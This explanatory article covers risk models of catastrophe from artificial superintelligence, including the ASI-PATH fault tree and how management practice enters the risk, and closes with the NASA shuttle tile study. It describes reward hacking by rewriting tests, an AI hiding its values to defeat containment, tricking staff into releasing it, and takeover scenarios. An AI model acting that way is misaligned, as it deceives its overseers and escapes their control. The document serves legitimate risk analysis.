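# How management and research practice could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe in building artificial superintelligence

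## How an organisation's conduct enters the risk

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Any builder would probably be an organisation with deadlines, budgets, a chain of command and habits about checking work. Some researchers think building ASI could cause a global catastrophe. The likelihood depends partly on how hard it is to make such a system safe at all. It also depends on what the organisation does: how carefully its staff run the training, how long they test the result, who may stop a run, and whether a warning reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

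*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines ASI in the way just given. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. It requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date is there so that the experts cannot first build an ASI and let it do the work. The paper distinguishes ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at only one thing, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, is neither.

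One route to ASI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the software or hardware that AI depends on, and the improved AI makes further improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", and the automation of AI research has only just begun. If AI does more of the research, the growth rate itself can rise as the systems improve. Frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before it becomes extreme, though nobody knows at what point they would do so here. Barrett and Baum call the rise in capability a takeoff, which is soft if it is slow enough for people to intervene along the way and hard if it is too fast for that.

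A goal is misaligned, with or without malice, when it differs from what the designers wanted in a way that matters. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) repeats the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at chess. The machine could keep taking humanity's resources to make sure it doesn't lose, and essentially exterminate people in the process. Training shapes how today's leading systems behave, and no engineer writes them a complete list of goals, so the way people run the training matters a great deal.

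An ASI catastrophe is a major global catastrophe, up to human extinction, caused by an ASI outside human control. The scenario in Barrett and Baum's 2016 paper has five steps: people create a "seed" AI that can improve itself; a takeoff follows; the takeoff produces one or more ASIs; these gain enough superiority over humanity to dominate the world; and they use that superiority to cause the catastrophe. For their analysis, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not in itself catastrophic, though they acknowledge that others would contest this.

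People carry out only the first step of that scenario, but they have several chances to prevent the rest. In their 2017 chapter, Barrett and Baum say the risk can be lowered by building safety mechanisms into the ASI or by managing the human process that produces it. They concentrate on the human process because it resembles research and development in other emerging technologies, such as synthetic biology, for which risk analysis methods already exist. Developers typically intend no harm, so accidents and unintended consequences are most of what needs managing.

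### The stages of a project

A frontier AI project, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, goes through roughly these stages:

1. Design. Researchers choose the network's architecture, its data, the computing budget and the behaviour they will aim for, and often try their ideas on small models first.
2. Pretraining. The network processes an enormous body of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months.
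3. Reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a piece of code. The score is the reward.
4. Evaluation. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, run structured tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do.
5. Use inside the company. Employees put the model to work on their own code and experiments, often before any customer sees it.
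6. Release. The company opens the model to customers or the public.

In practice, training, testing and release overlap. Evaluators test snapshots while training continues, and a company keeps revising a model after release. Outsiders can easily overlook a company's internal use of its models, but recursive self-improvement, in which an AI works on its own successors, would happen there. A catastrophe could therefore begin before release, and a company that saved its most careful checks for launch day would be too late to prevent it.

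Reinforcement learning has a well-known failure called reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model trained to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. Training then reinforces this behaviour because it is based only on the score.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is one way to catch such conduct. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an automated monitor, usually a second model, flags passages that look dangerous or dishonest. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a related experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs of an extra, unassigned task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, and METR also measured the effect of letting the reviewer see the other model's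 reasoning.

### Arising, noticing, acting

People affect whether a dangerous flaw arises, whether anyone notices it, and whether anyone acts in time. Ordinary engineering has many examples of each.

The way people do their work can introduce flaws into what they build. A builder who is behind schedule pours concrete on a freezing night. Water in the mix turns to ice before the concrete hardens, and the column never reaches its design strength. In an AI project, the equivalent might be a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour throughout a training run.

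An organisation can also fail to notice a flaw. If a pipeline crew X-rays only the welds that are easy to reach, a bad weld elsewhere can go into service with a clean inspection report. An evaluation can likewise miss a flaw in a model if it leaves out the situations in which the model behaves badly.

Suppose a lift mechanic finds frayed strands in a cable and tells the building manager, who keeps the lift running until after the holidays. The inspection worked, but the mechanic lacked stop authority, and the manager, who had it, did not use it. In an AI company, stop authority means the recognised power to halt a training run, a test or a release.

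A little arithmetic shows how the points combine. Let *a* be the probability that a dangerous flaw arises, *n* the probability that someone notices it if it does, and *t* the probability that someone who has noticed it gets it stopped in time. Harm follows when the flaw arises and either the noticing or the acting fails, so the probability of harm is

*a* × (1 − *n* × *t*)

With invented values of *a* = 0.1, *n* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, the probability is 0.028. If confusion about who may stop a run lowers *t* to 0.5, the probability more than doubles to 0.06, even though the technology and the quality of the tests haven't changed. A rushed schedule could worsen all three values together. With *a* = 0.15, *n* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.6, the probability is 0.096, more than three times the original figure. Risk analysts call a condition like this a common cause, and it makes a row of safeguards weaker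 than it looks on paper.

Someone who notices a problem also has to interpret it. In their 2017 chapter, Barrett and Baum cite research on near misses, which are disasters narrowly avoided by luck. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to lower their estimate of future risk, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to raise it. Two management teams could therefore see the same incident and draw opposite conclusions about whether to carry on.

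The time available to act depends on how fast the takeoff is, and in a hard takeoff nobody can intervene once it has started. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a fictional sudden loss of control in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones and humanity goes extinct. The measures it proposes mainly apply before control is lost. Developers should halt at an appropriate point, for example when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. This is difficult for an organisation because someone has to stop valuable work in response to a warning sign, before any damage has occurred.

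General risk management deals with many of the same issues in its own terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines unsolved problems at each step of the process by which organisations plan for risks, identify and analyse them, decide which are acceptable and reduce the others. It leaves out communication, monitoring and reporting to keep the survey manageable. This omission matters here because a warning travels through those channels from the person who notices a problem to the person who can act on it.

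### Which factors belong to the organisation

Management factors concern how leaders handle deadlines, budgets, authority and incentives. Research-process factors concern how staff do the technical work, including code review, training checks and tests. Outside conditions are those the organisation cannot decide for itself, above all the difficulty of the technical problem. Each kind can matter at each point, as these examples show.

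| Point | Research-process factor | Management factor | Outside condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw arises | Whether a second person reviews the grading code before a run | A deadline that leaves no time for the review | How hard it is to train a model towards the intended goals |
| Someone notices | How many kinds of situation the evaluations cover | The time and money that testers get | Whether the model can recognise a test |
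| Someone acts in time | Whether staff can pause a run and return to an earlier version | Who has stop authority, and what using it does to a career | How fast capabilities grow, and how close rivals are |

The categories in the table are not sharply separated. A rival's release date is an outside condition, but trying to beat it is a management decision. Inadequate testing is a fault in the research process, but it may happen because a manager gave the testers only a week. A risk estimate that treats the inadequate testing and the short deadline as separate causes may count one cause twice. Some people also think technical difficulty matters so much that the other categories hardly count.

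### How far off ASI is in December 2026

No AI meets either definition of ASI as of December 2026, but AI is already speeding up the research that could lead to it. METR examined this speed-up at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Forecasts differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace the best human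 AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many sceptics. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade. The recent record counts somewhat against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, apart from the heads of AI companies, who had expected slightly too much.

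Dramatic acceleration is already difficult to notice. Anthropic meets its published threshold for it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Crossing a warning line also does not mean that disaster is near. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic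 risk, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

No ASI catastrophe has happened yet, so evidence about conduct has to come from smaller failures at AI companies and from older fields of engineering. Analysts will find far more factors in that evidence than anyone could use. Barrett and Baum hope for a single integrated model that represents the most important factors relevant to policy "at a tractable level of detail", and they warn against trying to answer every question with it. An analyst therefore has to decide which factors, such as a skipped code review, a release date or an unclear line of authority, change the probability of ASI catastrophe enough that the model must include them.

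## The ASI-PATH fault tree and what it says about people

ASI-PATH, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, is an early attempt to show the routes to an ASI catastrophe in one diagram. Barrett and Baum posted it online in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the project's grant proposal, in which the team said it would "model the human process of developing ASI". The published diagram covers some parts of that process in detail but omits much of it.

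### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from a failure, called the top event, and branches down into its causes. Each node is an event or a condition, and logic gates join the nodes. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it are present, whereas any one cause is enough under an OR gate.

For example, a cellar floods if heavy rain falls AND the drainage fails. The drainage fails if the pump breaks OR the power goes out. If the chance in a given month is 0.2 for heavy rain, 0.1 for a broken pump and 0.05 for a power cut, and these events are independent, the drainage fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The cellar then floods with probability 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029. But a storm can both bring heavy rain and cut the power, in which case 0.029 is too low.

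*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that nuclear engineers use fault trees to find the combinations of failures that matter most and to estimate their probability. In the cellar example, the two minimal combinations are rain with a broken pump and rain with a power cut.

In an influence diagram, an arrow from one node to another means that the first makes the second more or less likely, without the strict logic of a fault tree's gates. Some nodes represent chance events, and others, called decision nodes, represent choices that somebody makes. Barrett and Baum use a fault tree for the causes of catastrophe and add arrows for five interventions that might prevent it.

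### Six conditions for catastrophe

At the top of ASI-PATH, catastrophe requires that an ASI gain "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world, and that it then act unsafely. Each half depends on three conditions. All six must hold:

1. Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible. Some researchers doubt that people could build even human-level AI.
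2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains the advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. A few writers expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative by themselves, and Bostrom and Omohundro, among others, disagree.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely. Bostrom thinks nothing could deter an ASI with that much power.

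Because every gate in the tree is an AND gate, preventing any one condition prevents the catastrophe. Developers have a great deal of influence over conditions 2, 3 and 4, and much less over the others.

The branch on creating a seed AI separates AI of novel design from emulation of a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain, converting the scan to digital form and running the simulation. Novel designs include an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, an AI partly based on the brain, and a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. The specialist most resembles the coding agents of 2026. The date of creation also matters, because an earlier seed AI would run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe.

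Containment has two layers. Limits on the takeoff keep the AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment keeps an ASI from gaining the advantage. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either layer fails, but in the next sentence they say both must fail. The second version fits their definition of containment, because either layer is enough if it holds. If both have to fail, the second layer is a backup, so a project can survive a mistake in the first.

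### Thirty ways to fail at safe goals

Condition 4 has the most detail. Attempts to give an AI safe goals fall into three groups. In the first, designers seek a mathematical proof before launch, for example that the AI's goals will stay the same as it improves itself. In the second, they use reward and punishment to bias the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. The third covers all other approaches.

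An attempt of any kind can fail in five ways:

- No attempt: nobody tries the approach.
- Theory failure: the idea itself is wrong, as when designers choose a goal that turns out to be dangerous.
- Implementation failure: the idea is sound, but a coding error or a hardware glitch spoils it.
- Adversary failure: someone or something interferes, such as a rogue member of the team, a competing project, a misguided governing body or another AI.
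- Other failure.

Each of the five kinds of failure can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes. Because OR gates join the kinds of failure and the two periods, one bad coding error can defeat an approach, however good its theory.

A proof would probably delay the launch, and even a correct proof doesn't guarantee safety. Biasing allows an earlier launch, which a team in a race might want, but it works only in a soft takeoff. Supporters of proofs worry that designers who skip them will wrongly expect the AI's goals to stay safe outside its training environment.

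Barrett and Baum were unsure how the safety measures combine, so they made a second version of the branch with two gates marked "AND/OR?". The lower gate joins the failures of four kinds of measure that designers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. If the gate is an AND, the pre-takeoff measures fail only when all four kinds fail, so the project needs just one to work. If it is an OR, any single failure defeats them, so the project needs all four. The upper gate marks the same uncertainty about how measures before takeoff combine with measures during it.

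The choice of gate greatly changes the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With an AND gate, the branch fails with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. With an OR gate, the probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. The same team doing the same work could face either figure, so for a manager deciding whether to skip a measure to save a month, the gate matters more than the quality of any one measure. Better estimates of the individual failures wouldn't show which gate is right, because the uncertainty is about the structure of the model. The ASI-PATH paper suggests giving each combination of gates its own probability.

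### Where people appear

Two of the five decision nodes concern overseeing and directing research. Review boards would judge how risky ASI projects are, and could forbid them, redirect funding or set rules for publication. The model is the US health department's review of biological research that could also cause harm, which affects whether the department funds a project and what safety procedures the researchers must follow. The diagram has arrows from review boards to every bottom node in the branch on creating a seed AI, and to the node for an ASI built without containment.

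Barrett and Baum expect the boards' effect to vary. A large, dedicated project is easier to review than an AI that emerges from existing networks. A national board may have no power over foreign projects, secret projects may escape review, and even a board with full access could misjudge the risk.

The node for encouraging safety research has an arrow to each of the 30 bottom nodes. Encouragement can mean money, open platforms for safe development or norms of responsibility among researchers. It is easier to arrange than a review board but has less institutional force. Its effect would vary from node to node. For example, persuading developers to attempt a proof at all might be fairly easy before takeoff, but there may be no time to develop a better theory during takeoff.

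The other decision nodes are confining the AI, using some AIs to police others, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up. The accompanying text also describes staff as gatekeepers whom an ASI might trick or persuade into letting it out.

Some of the developers' choices appear in the fault tree as chance nodes, including whether to attempt a safety measure ("no attempt") and whether to use containment ("created without superintelligence containment"). That makes sense for a funder or regulator who wants to know what developers will probably do, but it is less useful to the developers, who make these choices themselves.

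### What has no node

ASI-PATH describes in detail how a dangerous flaw could arise, but hardly covers how someone might notice it and act. It has no node for test quality, deadlines, passing warnings upwards or the authority to stop work.

Suppose two teams have the same mistaken theory. One finds the mistake in an evaluation and halts the run, while the other has a weaker evaluation and carries on. An analyst could give the second team a higher probability of theory failure, but that number would mix the quality of the theory with the quality of the testing, and nobody could tell from it which one to improve.

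Haste to meet deadlines is a common cause behind several nodes, including coding errors, theory failures and missing containment, and an analyst who estimates them one by one will miss the connection. An influence diagram could include a node for the schedule, with an arrow to each of them. Barrett and Baum call their choice of decision nodes illustrative, so adding one would fit the model.

The diagram comes closest to including stop authority in its review boards, which can recommend that a project stop but are outside the project. It omits the engineer who sees something odd during a run and the manager who can end the run.

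The team had some of this in mind. According to Kumar, it wanted to model, for example, whether people can observe and test an AI, recognise a dangerous design and shut it down in time. In 2016 the team also had a longer document of about 100 pages, which it hoped to turn into a book. The gap extends well beyond this model. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, write that work on AI risk has given far less attention to organisations than to the capabilities of the systems. They draw on the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. A node that records only whether developers attempted a measure would not detect such a case.

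### The race and the value of a test

The 2017 companion chapter on research and development deals more directly with schedule pressure. Barrett and Baum describe a race in which society must develop adequate safety measures before ASI to avoid catastrophe, so the risk is the probability that ASI comes first. Regulation or covert sabotage could delay ASI, and funding could speed up the development of safety measures. This model is more pessimistic than ASI-PATH, in which an ASI without human safety measures might still make its own goals safe or be deterred.

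An analyst would need probabilities for when ASI and the safety measures will arrive. When the chapter appeared, forecasters had several models for the arrival of ASI and much less for the arrival of safety measures. Data are scarce, so the estimates have to come largely from expert judgement, and AI experts have a poor record as forecasters. The chapter recommends that ASI experts help design the model and that specialists in technological forecasting estimate how long the steps take and what they cost. The model should include intermediate steps so that analysts can see early whether the forecasts are going wrong.

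Barrett and Baum also warn against automatically averaging experts' answers. Two experts may give different numbers because they make different assumptions about how the world works, and an average hides that disagreement.

The chapter then turns to the value of information, which can help a company decide how much a test is worth. Suppose the company can release a model or shelve it. Releasing a sound model earns 10 units, releasing a flawed one loses 50, shelving earns nothing, and the chance of a flaw is 0.1. Releasing the model untested has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect test would let the company release the model only if it is sound, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference, 5 units, is the expected value of perfect information and the most that any test could be worth here.

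The method is hard to apply when the possible loss is human extinction. Published valuations of preventing extinction run from $600 trillion to infinity, and the ordinary comparison no longer works if the loss is infinite. The chapter therefore takes avoiding an ASI catastrophe as a fixed objective and looks for the cheapest way to achieve it.

### Putting numbers on a disagreement

ASI-PATH had no probabilities at first. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, supplied some, using a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. With six conditions under AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is the product

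*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃ × *P*₄ × *P*₅ × *P*₆

They set *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₆ to 1 for convenience and estimated the other three from each man's arguments. Then they weighted each position by how convincing they found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Probability (Bostrom / Goertzel) | Weight (Bostrom / Goertzel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails (*P*₃) | An AI can hide its real values until it is strong enough to strike | An AI will reveal bad values before it learns to deceive | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
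| Human attempts at safe goals fail (*P*₄) | Teaching an AI human values is very difficult | It is harder than teaching most concepts, but feasible | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe (*P*₅) | An AI will protect the goals it has | Superintelligent minds will converge on shared values | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 |

The weighted estimates are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, and the resulting probability of catastrophe is about 0.25. The probability is 0.26 with equal weights, 0.51 using only Bostrom's arguments, and 0.1 using only Goertzel's.

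Baum and colleagues have low confidence in these figures, which they estimated with little effort and mainly as an illustration. They think 0.25 is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because *P*₂, the probability that people create a seed AI and it takes off, should be well below 1. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, in which case the true figure could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

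Whether people can detect an AI's bad values barely affects the total. The team gave Goertzel's view a weight of 0.9 partly because the AI of the time could recognise faces but could not keep up a web of lies. That argument dates from 2017, but reversing the weights raises the total only from 0.25 to 0.29, because the team assumed that the dispute changes *P*₃ by no more than 0.1. The small effect is therefore not evidence that good evaluations hardly matter.

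The calculation has no separate variable for human effort, but effort affects some of its probabilities. Baum and colleagues point out that a clumsy deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard to catch it. Likewise, *P*₄ depends on how hard people try to make the goals safe. A careful company and a careless one should therefore have different values of *P*₃ and *P*₄.

How strictly an AI is confined also affects both *P*₃ and *P*₄. Stricter confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it may raise *P*₄ by cutting the AI off from the people it could learn human values from. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would work in isolation, while Goertzel thinks an open project would be safer. The paper leaves open how strict confinement should be, since nobody has measured its effect on *P*₃ and *P*₄.

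### How later models differ

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Baum later turned to existing systems and considered whether language models could take over the world. He concluded that extreme measures might be unwarranted and favoured monitoring AI systems for the characteristics that a takeover may need. Such monitoring can provide warnings, but someone still has to act on them.

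Newer pathway models also cover more kinds of catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces six, each from a hazard through an event to its consequences, without assigning probabilities. One is a gradual loss of control, in which many AI systems take over work and people slowly lose their autonomy. ASI-PATH would miss this because it only covers catastrophes in which an ASI gains decisive advantage. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) combines fault and event trees in a bowtie diagram, with six threats on one side of a loss of control, six consequences on the other, and barriers along the pathways.

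Analysts now estimate probabilities more systematically. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each parameter for several levels of AI capability, so analysts can update the risk estimate when a more capable model appears. Loss of control is still hard to quantify. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that little empirical evidence supports estimates of AI catastrophe and recommends additional ways to express uncertainty.

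Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using fault trees in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which models a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They objected that fault trees trace accidents to failed parts and a clear triggering event, whereas control can erode while every part works normally. The objection is only partly fair to ASI-PATH, whose nodes include conditions such as "no attempt" as well as broken parts. It is stronger on timing, because a correct order to shut down an agent may arrive after the damage if approval took too long or an alert sat in a queue. A fault tree can have a node for "too late", but the node's probability depends on how long the order takes to arrive compared with how long the damage takes to happen, and the tree doesn't model either.

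Several factors missing from ASI-PATH are central to this newer model. In companies' published safety frameworks and other public sources, Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as having the power to pause or restrict an AI's work, or as responsible for incident reporting. They found a named person or body with authority to expand deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may have such people without naming them publicly. The team also describes how pressure for productivity could weaken safeguards together: exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers get more code to check but no more time. The team derived these possible failures from public documents and declined to rank them or estimate their probability without companies' internal data.

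*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has separate variables for organisational vulnerability and competitive pressure and does not assume that the pathways are independent, but it gives no numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives numbers but models the organisation in much less detail. In its main scenario, which takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, three companies go through an 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. With a starting risk of 25%, the same proportional cut in the underlying hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%. These inputs are judgements for a scenario, and the model does not show which test, deadline or manager inside a company would produce the improvement.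 Decades earlier, engineers had combined that kind of organisational detail with probabilities in a risk study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

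## The space shuttle tile study: management put into a risk estimate

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA approached Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the shuttle. She passed over the O-rings, the rubber seals that had failed on *Challenger*, and chose the tiles that shield the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle, from the heat of re-entry. She reasoned that NASA would work on the last disaster anyway, "so let's try to get the next one" (Ruvinsky, 2003, *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*). According to Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were already worried about the tiles. NASA's *Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team* recorded that in December 1988 the orbiter *Atlantis* had returned from a successful mission with substantial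 tile damage on its lower right side.

Paté-Cornell and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck worked from the records of the first 33 flights. They delivered their report to NASA in December 1990 and published papers on it in 1993 and 1994.

### From a loose tile to a lost shuttle

An orbiter had more than 20,000 tiles, and it could lose one without harm. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck therefore divided the surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each, which they list in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994):

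1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is poor.
2. The neighbouring tiles follow once the first is gone.
3. Hot gas burns through the skin, given the final size of the bare patch.
4. The burn-through destroys a critical subsystem under the skin, such as the hydraulic lines.

The danger in a zone depends on the product of these probabilities, so the hottest tiles are not always the most critical. As an invented example, suppose a bare patch in a hot zone burns through with probability 0.5, but there is little beneath it, so a burn-through destroys the shuttle with probability 0.02. In a cooler zone, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.01 for the hot zone and 0.08 for the cooler one, so if tiles in both zones are equally likely to come off, the cooler zone is eight times as dangerous.

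Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck overlaid the damage maps from the 33 flights to find where debris had struck. The hits clustered under the right wing, which led them to a fault in the external tank, which feeds the engines during launch. Small pieces of insulating foam had come loose where a fuel line was attached along the tank's right side.

They estimated that tile failure would destroy the shuttle on about 1 flight in 1,000, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of this risk. On average, each of these tiles therefore carried about 32 times the risk of a tile elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result* places the most vulnerable areas under the crew compartment and on the undersides of the wings near the fuselage.

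*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes about 10% of the total risk to the tiles, which implies a total of around 1 in 100 per flight. A broader NASA-funded study in 1995 put the chance of losing the shuttle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76. Before *Challenger*, management had claimed 1 in 100,000, according to Jones, a NASA engineer.

### Why the bonds were weak

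Paté-Cornell also went to Kennedy Space Center to watch the technicians who maintained the tiles. The technicians had found a few tiles with very poor bonds, which could result from glue drying before anyone pressed the tile into place. Such a tile could pass the standard pull test and still come off when debris hit it, or perhaps under strong vibration. The best check was a "wiggle test" that only experienced technicians learned to do.

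NASA paid tile technicians slightly less than machinists and other technicians, so the tile crews tended to lose experienced people to other jobs. Those who stayed were under considerable pressure to get the orbiter ready for its next flight. At least one had started spitting into the glue to make it cure faster, which could weaken the bond. NASA also divided responsibility among three centers. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the external tank, Kennedy looked after the tiles, and Johnson Space Center in Houston set the maintenance procedures. Paté-Cornell concluded that most of the risk came from possible human error, which in many cases resulted directly from management decisions.

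Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation that could break off and hit the tiles. They calculated that these improvements could cut the tile risk by about 70%, from 10 in 10,000 flights to 3. With this figure, a manager can compare better maintenance with new hardware by how much each would reduce the risk.

Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine for *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) that the three centres responded differently. Kennedy ran special tests on the zones she had marked as most critical. She heard that Marshall had strengthened how the foam was attached, and that managers at Johnson saw no reason in the report to change the maintenance procedures. NASA also raised the technicians' wages, which reduced turnover. But it did not develop an effective way to test the tile bonds without damaging them,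 and astronauts still could not repair a gap in the heat shield in orbit.

NASA thought the estimate was too high and had a contractor redo it. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had treated weakly bonded tiles as the warning sign. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead, and since only one had come off in 68 flights, the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell thought tile losses were too rare to provide usable statistics, while technicians could find weak bonds before a tile was lost.

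### What Columbia confirmed

About a minute after *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a chunk of foam tore away from the external tank and struck the left wing. Nobody saw the impact until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day (NASA, 2011). *Columbia* broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The following day, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own.

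The accident confirmed that the tank's foam deserved attention, because it could damage the heat shield badly enough to destroy the orbiter, but it did not confirm the tile estimate. The accident board found, in findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the foam critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing. That edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, not tiles, and Paté-Cornell says she generally did not examine them. A single accident also could not have distinguished a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 3,000.

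Paté-Cornell writes that a prize jury marked the study down because she and Fischbeck could not prove that their advice would save NASA money, and that the *Columbia* accident later proved it. That claim is too strong, because better tile bonds would not have protected the leading edge, and if Marshall did reinforce the foam, a large piece still came off. She was more careful in 2003, when she told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis, not a prediction.

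### System, action, management

Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy turned this way of tracing causes into a general method, System-Action-Management. In *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996), they objected that standard risk analysis concentrated on the physical system and left out how the organisation affects the system's parts. An analyst using their method starts with the ways the system can fail, then identifies the human actions that make each failure more or less likely, and finally asks how management affects those actions.

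Let *F* be a failure, *M* a way of managing the work, and *a* one of the actions that people might take. Then

*P*(*F* | *M*) = Σₐ *P*(*a* | *M*) × *P*(*F* | *a*)

The vertical bar means "given". For each possible action, the analyst multiplies the probability that people take it under this management by the probability of failure if they do, then adds up the results.

Suppose a technician either follows the gluing procedure, which leaves a weak bond with probability 0.001, or takes a shortcut, which leaves one with probability 0.05. On a rushed schedule technicians take the shortcut 10% of the time, and on a relaxed one 1% of the time. All these numbers are invented. The probability of a weak bond is then

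- rushed: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059
- relaxed: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149

The rushed schedule makes weak bonds about four times as common, though the glue and the tiles are the same. The formula assumes that management affects the failure only through the listed actions. If haste also makes inspectors careless, the analyst has to add the inspection:

| | Rushed | Relaxed |
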